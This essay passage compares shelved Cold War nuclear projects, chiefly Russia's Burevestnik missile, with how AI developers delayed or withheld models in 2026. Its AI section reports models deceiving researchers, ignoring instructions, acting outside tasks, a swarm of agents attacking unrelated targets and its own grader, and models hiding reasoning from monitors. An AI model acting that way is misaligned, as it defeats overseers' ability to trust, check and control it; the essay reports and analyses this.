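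The treaty may have had its clearest effect on the very large bomb that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had requested that March, because it blocked full-scale tests of a weapon that did have a military requirement.

### The later treaties

Most of the other treaties came too late to stop any of the American projects.

| Treaty | Signed | Relevant terms | State of the American projects |
|---|---|---|---|
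| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water; no debris across borders | Orion and Plowshare were still running; the nuclear aircraft and radiological weapons had ended |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Orion had ended two years earlier |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Article V promises the benefits of peaceful explosions to countries without nuclear weapons | The last crater test came five months later; gas experiments continued until 1973 |
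| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | No single peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons | Plowshare's last explosion was three years earlier |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | No nuclear explosions of any kind | Plowshare had been over for about twenty years |

Article V promised other countries access to the technology instead of banning it. Seaborg told President Johnson's meeting that Brazil and India wanted their own nuclear explosives, and that the United States had offered them Plowshare's services to prevent this. But he acknowledged that digging projects abroad would require a change to the 1963 treaty, so the Americans were promising a service they could not legally provide in full. No country ever received the service, and in 1974 India tested its own nuclear device, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

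The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the 1976 treaty until 1990. By then both had ended their programmes of peaceful explosions, the Soviet Union a year earlier. World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the comprehensive test ban, which would also outlaw peaceful explosions underground, has still not entered into force.

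## How long a technology stays undeployed

The United States has not revived any of the seven projects since it finally ended them. Russia, however, is testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, sixty years after the Pentagon lost interest in Pluto. A decision to hold back a dangerous technology can protect people for long only if it survives new leaders, new rivals and better engineering. Whether it does depends partly on how the work stopped.

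### Four ways of stopping

A pause leaves the team, equipment and budget in place, so work can start again within months. Mothballing puts the hardware and drawings in storage while the people move to other jobs. A ban makes restarting illegal but still technically possible. Loss of know-how makes restarting impossible, at least for a while, even if everyone wants to resume.

| Technology | How it stopped | How long that lasted | What ended it or has kept it going |
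|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet nuclear tests | Pause, November 1958 | Under 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Neutron bomb production | Pause, April 1978 | About 3 years | A new president |
| Nuclear explosions in the air | Ban, 1963 | 46 years since any country's last one | Underground tests and, later, computer simulation were good substitutes |
| Nuclear-powered missile | Mothballing, 1964 | 61 years until a long flight | The Russian president wanted one |
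| Gigaton bomb | Design work lapsed in the 1950s | About 70 years | Hardly anyone has a use for it |

The ban on explosions in the air has lasted well. Even China and France, which never signed the treaty, eventually moved their tests underground. China's last explosion in the air was in 1980. Other nuclear bans look shakier. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in November 2023. It also reports that American officials think Russia is developing a way to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty has forbidden since 1967. One of the satellites thought to be involved seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025.

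### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

President Vladimir Putin announced the Burevestnik cruise missile, which NATO calls Skyfall, in March 2018. By 2019 Russia had tested it at least 13 times, and American intelligence and Western analysts counted only two partial successes, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

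On 8 August 2019 a reactor exploded on a barge in the White Sea, shortly after a crew lifted it from the seabed. The explosion killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and two soldiers. Radiation rose temporarily in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The Russian weather service reported short-lived fission products in the air there, then deleted its statement. Over the following week Russia switched off its stations in the international test-ban monitoring network along the plume's expected path.

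The accident led Russia to move its tests of the missile to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) describes satellite radar images from August 2021 that showed preparations for a launch there. The analyst Decker Eveleth told RFE/RL that the Russians didn't give up even though people had died.

Russia says that on 21 October 2025 a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres on nuclear power in about 15 hours. Norway confirmed the launch, and its officials said the missile had flown much longer than before but gave no distance. Putin declared the testing complete and ordered the armed forces to start preparing infrastructure for deployment. He also acknowledged that substantial work remained, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*.

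In May 2026 Putin told officials that the work was "in the final stage", TASS reported. A probable base stands beside a nuclear weapons store about 360 kilometres north of Moscow. It has nine launch pads, but by March 2026 builders had finished only four of the nine structures that Kristensen and colleagues think are garages for the launchers.

Testing was evidently not complete either. In August 2026 Russia sent two missile-tracking aircraft, a radar plane and a group of support ships to Novaya Zemlya, and closed part of the Barents Sea to air traffic, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026). Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that the ships had probably carried out a rehearsal. No report of a launch seems to have followed, although Russia does not announce every test. Russia has still not deployed the missile, but it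 is clearly trying to.

### How two engineers reconstructed the engine

*Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), by Hecla and Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concludes that the missile's engine is closer to the one General Electric was building for the nuclear bomber than to Pluto's. Many people had assumed the missile was a new Pluto when Putin announced it.

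They measured the missile in Russian defence ministry videos of the factory by comparing it with objects whose size they could look up, including a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. It is about 9.5 metres long with a wingspan of 5.6 metres, and its long, narrow wings and blunt body suit flight below the speed of sound. They also tracked puffs of smoke behind the booster rockets from frame to frame, which gave a speed of about 79 percent of the speed of sound (Mach 0.79 ± 0.13).

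The October 2025 flight provides a rough check. It covered 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of 933 kilometres an hour, or about Mach 0.8 in air at −10°C.

From the size of the wings, Hecla and Kemp estimated that the missile weighs about 3,300 kilograms and needs 3.45 kilonewtons of thrust to cruise. A nuclear turbojet of this kind needs roughly 1.25 megawatts of heat for each kilonewton, so

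*reactor power = 3.45 × 1.25 ≈ 4.3 megawatts*

That is less than a hundredth of what Pluto's reactor produced. A ramjet has no compressor, so it works poorly below the speed of sound. It would need more than 50 megawatts to keep the Burevestnik flying, and the reactor would have to fit inside a body 85 centimetres wide. That reactor would have to produce at least three times as much power per unit of volume as any known air-cooled reactor.

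The evidence for a direct cycle, in which air passes straight through the reactor, is weaker. The missile can probably carry only about 1,100 kilograms of reactor and shielding, and the pumps and heat exchangers of an indirect cycle would use up much of that. Hecla told NPR that a direct cycle was "almost certain" (*Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous*, carried by Michigan Public), but the paper does not rule out an indirect cycle.

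In either design, neutrons from the reactor make the air radioactive. Hecla and Kemp calculate at least 5 terabecquerels for every megawatt-hour. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) For the flight Russia described, that comes to

*4.3 megawatts × 15 hours × 5 ≈ 320 terabecquerels*

Nearly all of this is argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours, so very little is left after a day. Most of it forms outside the missile, where escaping neutrons hit the surrounding air. Even with a tonne of shielding, over a hundred times as much argon-41 forms there in the model as in the air going through the core. A sealed cooling circuit would therefore prevent very little of the argon-41, though it would hold back the longer-lived fission products that leak from the fuel. The estimate leaves out those products and any pieces of the core that wear away in the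 hot air.

Iversen knows of no radiation detected abroad after the flights from Novaya Zemlya, but the wind may have carried any radiation away from foreign detectors. People who live or work near the test site are probably in the most danger, especially if a missile crashes.

### Why Russia wanted what the Pentagon did not

Outside experts see little military reason for the Burevestnik. CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that Russia can already reach the United States with its ballistic missiles. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who reported the 2021 preparations, told NPR that the missile was "kind of useless". It could approach from an unexpected direction, but a subsonic missile is not especially hard to shoot down once found, and satellites may detect its boosters at launch. Hecla and Kemp expect heat, wear and radiation damage to limit its flight time to between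 tens and hundreds of hours.

Putin's stated reason is American missile defence, particularly the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited it. Pluto's supporters had also wanted insurance against Soviet defences. The argument has some merit, since nobody knows how good missile defences will be in 2045. But CSIS notes that in 2001 Putin said the American withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already get past such defences.

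Other explanations have more to do with Kremlin politics than with strategy. Hecla suspects that someone in the nuclear industry may have got Putin's attention, or that the reactor is a step towards long-endurance drones or power supplies in space. In their paper, Hecla and Kemp call the Burevestnik a "prestige weapon". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the share of modern weapons in Russia's long-range nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, and that Putin seemed much less concerned about this than about new systems such as the Burevestnik.

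Experts also disagree about why Pluto was cancelled. CSIS attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns. Hecla and Kemp say that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for Pluto, or for an earlier plan to put a reactor in the Snark cruise missile. Committee records from 1964 support Hecla and Kemp's account. The Burevestnik also supports it, though more weakly, because critics still can't identify a mission for the new missile that ballistic missiles don't already perform.

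But the lack of demand was specific to Washington in 1964. McNamara could refuse to state a requirement, and Congress could refuse the money. Putin wanted a nuclear-powered missile, the Burevestnik, and nobody in Russia seems to have been able to stop him, even after about a dozen failures and seven deaths. A technology that one government abandoned as pointless may therefore still be pursued by another, which may want it for prestige or judge its usefulness differently. Restraint in Washington would not have prevented the Burevestnik either, unless Moscow had agreed to the same restraint.

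### Peaceful explosions in the Soviet Union and India

The Soviet Union soon departed from American caution on peaceful nuclear explosions. It carried out 122 of them between 1965 and 1988, using 128 explosives, according to *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998). The American program, Plowshare, carried out 27. The Soviet explosives ranged from 0.01 to 140 kilotons, but most were between 2 and 20, smaller than any the Americans used to release natural gas.

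Soviet engineers tried 13 applications, and two account for more than half of the explosions. One was making caverns in underground salt to store gas condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas. The other was deep seismic sounding, in which scientists use distant stations to record the waves from an explosion and map rock far below the surface. Neither required a crater, so the test-ban treaty was much less of an obstacle than it was for canals.

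The Soviet Union used the technology regularly, so non-deployment in the United States was a local outcome that owed a good deal to American prices, laws and voters. The Soviet state was its own customer and didn't need voters' approval, whereas American projects had to persuade gas companies to buy and, in Colorado, win a referendum. American companies also had decent substitutes for the two main Soviet uses, because they could wash caverns out of salt with water and survey rock with ordinary explosives.

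The Soviet programme also shows that a government can give up a technology it has used for 23 years. The programme ended while Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking a complete nuclear test ban and the Soviet public was more worried about radiation after Chernobyl, so concern about harm may have played some part. Russia has not resumed peaceful nuclear explosions since, though it has been willing to fly a nuclear reactor in the Arctic.

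India's case is different because its main interest was probably never civilian. On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India called the test peaceful, but no programme of canals or gas wells followed. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested nuclear weapons the following year.

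American caution about using nuclear explosives for excavation could hardly have stopped a government that wanted to learn how to make a bomb. American enthusiasm for the idea may even have helped such a government, because Plowshare and the promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made "peaceful nuclear explosion" a respectable phrase. Anyone tracking whether a technology stays undeployed has to look at what people could do with it, whatever they call it.

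### Does somebody always build it in the end?

The Burevestnik looks like good evidence for the old suspicion that if something can be built, somebody will eventually build it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

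The idea is plausible because there are many governments and companies, their motives differ, and knowledge accumulates. A project that is too hard or too expensive for one generation may be easy for a later one. If even a small fraction of those able to build something want it in any given decade, the chance that nobody ever does gets smaller as the decades pass. With a constant 10 percent chance per decade, for instance,

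*chance that nobody has built it after 60 years = 0.9⁶ ≈ 53 percent*

and after 200 years it is about 12 percent. But the chance need not be constant. Hydraulic fracturing got better, so a gas company has much less reason to want a nuclear explosive now than it had in 1973. Accurate missiles did the same for the gigaton bomb. Better technology can bring an abandoned project within reach, and it can also make the project permanently pointless.

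Bostrom's conjecture is worded in terms of capabilities rather than particular machines, so most of the seven projects do not count against it. The United States never got its nuclear-powered bomber, but it can strike any target in the world by other means. Similarly, nobody dug a canal with nuclear explosives, but engineers can dig canals without them.

This also makes the conjecture hard to test. If nobody has built something after seventy years, a defender can reply that it was unimportant or that seventy years isn't long enough. The Burevestnik supports the cruder claim about machines better than Bostrom's conjecture, because a missile with almost unlimited range adds little to what Russia could already do.

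Bostrom's conjecture also has no deadline, and timing may be what matters to anyone trying to hold back a dangerous technology. The 61 years between Pluto's cancellation and the Russian flight covered the rest of the Cold War. Bostrom argues elsewhere that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive and should try to get the protective ones first.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

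The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged another assumption of the "somebody always builds it" view, that an invention cannot be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore described spending many years learning to judge how far to trust a computer model and whether a design change would matter, and finding out from tests when they were wrong.

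If testing and design work stop, the people who did that work retire, and their successors have the documents but not the judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented this way, so that a country would have to do much of the inventing again. They did not claim that the loss would be permanent.

Early bomb programs offer some evidence that a lack of skill slows a country down. Los Alamos opened in April 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. Britain decided to build its own in January 1947 and needed nearly six years, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American bomb from its spies in 1945 and still took four years. But much of that time went into making enough plutonium, so the delays can't all be attributed to a lack of skill.

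A better example is a secret material, code-named Fogbank, in an American submarine missile warhead. When the United States began refurbishing the warhead around 2000, the factory that made Fogbank had not done so since the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the people who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the warhead by at least a year. Engineers eventually found that the material had worked because of an impurity in the original ingredients that nobody had known was important. They did manage to make Fogbank again, so a rich government that badly wanted the material had lost it for a few years at most.

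The Burevestnik is ambiguous evidence on whether losing experienced people slows development. Russian media date the programme to 2001, so it took about 24 years to produce a long flight, whereas Pluto reached a full-power ground run seven years after it started. A shortage of experienced people may explain some of the difference, but so may a shortage of money, and flying a reactor is harder than running one on a test stand. Russia may also have kept some of the old skill. Soviet engineers started up a small experimental reactor for aircraft propulsion in 1974, and Russian sources trace the Burevestnik's engine to a Soviet design bureau that had worked on nuclear aircraft in the 1950s.

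Documents and computers can replace part of what retired engineers knew. Using only public information, Hecla and Kemp modelled a reactor that would fit Russia's nuclear-powered missile and produce enough heat, down to air channels 3 to 5 millimetres wide. Most of the recent research on uncrewed nuclear aircraft comes from China, and every paper they found from 2018 to 2026 was a computer study, with no sign of an experiment. But engineers cannot learn from a model how to make thousands of ceramic parts that survive for hours in hot, fast-moving air, or how to lift a reactor off the seabed without killing the crew. Russia had to learn those things by trying. However much skill had been lost, the loss delayed the missile's development but did not stop it.

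## AI systems held back from release or training

Russia had to relearn by trial and error how to fly a reactor, but anyone with a copy of a trained AI model and enough suitable computers can run it almost at once. Holding back an AI system therefore depends partly on what people do with it after it is built. During 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, between them shelved a finished model, kept research methods secret and delayed training. They also proposed limits on what any developer could train.

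### Four ways to hold back a model

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training. In pretraining, computers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of a text well. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well.

A developer can decide not to train a model, or to train it later. Once the model is trained, the developer can leave it unused, use it only inside the company, release it to selected users, or release it to everybody with some abilities blocked.

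Deciding not to train a model is much like deciding not to build a bomber. Limiting who gets a finished model resembles Reagan's decision to build neutron warheads but keep them in the United States. A finished model that its developer keeps to itself has no close parallel among the nuclear projects. Pluto's reactor did nothing between runs and could not help design a better reactor, whereas a developer might still use a withheld model to help design a better one.

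A company can use an unreleased model for research. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes how an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased model can also earn the company money by making its staff more productive and helping to build the products it sells.

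An unreleased model can also do harm. Mills says unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading their work. OpenAI was evidently still training or testing them. Even a model that nobody means to use has to run during training and testing, and somebody could steal the model file afterwards.

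A model that a company runs internally every day is in regular use, so it counts as deployed under the definition applied to the nuclear projects, even though it has fewer users than a released model.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer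 intends. In these tests, it had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The five questions used for the nuclear projects are fairly easy to answer here, except the one about concern. The model worked, and OpenAI wanted it enough to have planned a release month. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it had to persuade Wall Street that it was growing fast while assuring governments that its models were safe. GPT-6 Astra, only a few weeks old, was a good substitute, so OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than its whole product.

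It is hard to tell whether a company held back an AI system out of concern about harm or about quality. An agent that deceives people and oversteps its instructions is both dangerous to outsiders and a bad product, and a company might hold it back for the same reason it would hold back accounting software that produced false figures. OpenAI's decision counts as restraint if the company feared a public outcry over another hack, because the outcry would come from people worried about harm, but it was an ordinary product decision if the company feared customer complaints about poor work.

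Just before the decision, there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra. The chance might have been 60 percent if the misbehaviour could only have annoyed paying customers. These figures are guesses, like those for the nuclear projects. They imply that the chance of holding the model back would have been 40 percent instead of 80 without concern about harm to others, so there is an even chance that this concern kept it back.

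Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have delayed the abilities it was meant to offer by about a month. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra by training the shelved model further, it fixed a faulty product and then sold it. OpenAI gave up more if it had to discard the earlier work, but customers still waited only until November.

### Abilities reserved for selected users

OpenAI tried a staged release with its text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions step by step. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version of the full-size model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November. A sceptical blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026),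 calls GPT-2 "quaint, not dangerous" in hindsight. The staged release delayed access to the full model, but OpenAI could not have made the delay last much longer by acting alone.

GPT-6 Astra was a more serious case. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Concern about cyberattacks evidently changed who got these abilities and when. But OpenAI intended only to delay wider access to them, and it could still sell the model's other abilities. Giving defenders early access may also be good business, because companies pay for security.

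Governments can impose such limits too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but didn't say what the danger was, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was restraint in the sense used here or an attempt to protect the United States by keeping a useful tool from rivals.

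### Methods for breaking codes

Anthropic and OpenAI have held back knowledge as well as models. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms.

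Anthropic, by contrast, had published similar discoveries in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is against AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds than people use in practice. Neither attack affected any system in use.

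This is about as close to a controlled comparison as these cases offer. The same company published attacks that endangered nobody and withheld ones that might, very probably because of the danger to others. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and government officials were also involved in the December decision, and both companies rely on the affected cryptography themselves. The companies stood to gain mainly scientific credit from publishing, but they could get much of that by announcing the discovery without the method.

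The companies don't expect the methods to stay secret forever. They note in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. They want people to move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Withholding the methods is therefore a delay made out of concern for others, and it is sensible because defenders can use the time to switch standards.

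Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the attacks are expensive or take time to put into practice.

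Outsiders also cannot tell what the government will do with the weaknesses. The National Security Agency protects American communications, but it also spies on foreign ones. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to work on offensive cyber operations. If the agency knows about a weakness that two companies keep from the public, it may still be able to use it.

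### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the most capable future models for internal use only.

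OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Anthropic's reply is persuasive on the main point. Keeping a model inside the company stops the public from misusing it, but does much less to protect against a model that misbehaves on its own. Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to monitors. A company that uses such a model every day depends on being able to monitor its reasoning.

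Allowing internal use also leaves developers with much of the temptation to build stronger models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer that kept its best model to itself would lose some sales but could still use it to build the next one. According to Mills, companies could also let outsiders benefit through products for business and science. If Anthropic or OpenAI adopted such a policy, it would limit distribution while development continued, and a few companies would have the strongest AI to themselves.

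Neither company has announced it will permanently keep its frontier models internal. Mills relied on anonymous insiders, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Until either company names a model it would otherwise have released, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding anything permanently or just finishing its tests.

### Training that started late or stopped

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January. Staff used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier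 model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since it would use up half of a three-month lead. The main aims were to secure the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Concern about harm was probably part of the motive, but Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to improve security, because the weights are among its most valuable property and it had just sold shares to the public. Anthropic still plans to train the model after the delay.

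On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the passage. A company that gives up computing time and competitive position has a much stronger claim to restraint than one that holds back a faulty product. But the pause ended, so it too was a delay, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what it lost.

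### Proposals to slow everyone down

Holding back puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals do the same. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down". On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

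Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers have models worth studying. His other reason is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

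In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require frontier developers to accept risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. The law would also set speed limits on AI that improves AI and let the government block risky training. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

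The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that its makers can't stop:

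*6 × 14 days = 84 days*

With Amodei's longer periods, the result would be 360 to 540 days. Both figures assume that progress stops completely during the wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. Amodei answers that even a two-week wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so regardless of what its rivals do.

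OpenAI's leaders want to limit capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need to have safeguards in place before each step up. Such a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text:

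*loss = −average of ln(probability given to the fragment that actually came next)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. That is equivalent to raising the probability given to the right fragment each time from 37 percent to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is equivalent to a probability of about 50 percent for the right fragment. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they have better ways to monitor what AI is doing.

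Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits each word into more fragments than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict the same page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one developer splits the page into 250 fragments and the other into 320, their losses per fragment are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second model seems to have passed a limit of 0.68. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same code.

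Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the more serious problem that training after pretraining can make a model more capable with little change in its loss. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because of such training. If developers limited only pretraining, Kaplan argued, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki did propose using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the objection is a reason to choose them carefully.

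Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) started from a very different position but also argued against letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

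The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But some of Amodei's terms would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. A waiting period would most burden whoever had the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei's demands that states stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz supports those demands, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

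The table separates what the two companies have promised or proposed from what they say they have already done.

| Company | Promised or proposed | Already done, by its own account | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones; a law with a longer wait for everyone | Put off pretraining by at least six weeks; delayed one model's full internal use; paused general releases; admitted outside evaluators | Amodei; The Straits Times |
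| OpenAI | Limits on capability that all developers would share | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; paused training and evaluation of its top models in September; tightened its release requirements; published its perplexity scores | Mills; Pachocki; Ray; The Rupture Brief |

Everything in the "already done" column can be reversed, and none of it depends on a rival doing the same. Neither the shared limits nor the longer wait is in place yet. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, including METR's, could in principle check whether the company keeps its promises. Altman and Brockman named no outside body to do the same for OpenAI.

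## Does the nuclear record show that dangerous AI can be held back?

Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models by weeks or months, and either company could change its mind tomorrow. People who hope for firmer limits may find the nuclear projects encouraging, but getting from those projects to AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. Powerful people wanted some technologies that were feasible and dangerous, and yet nobody deployed them.
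2. In some of these cases, concern about harm to others decided the outcome.
3. The conditions that made this possible hold for AI too, or people can create them.
4. Restraint of the same kind, lasting about as long, would be enough to prevent a disaster.

If any of the four is false, the argument fails, although a weaker premise may still support a more modest conclusion.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

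Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology draw lessons from other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. They cover the first years of the atomic bomb, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules for industry, but do not treat cancelled machines like Pluto as a separate subject.

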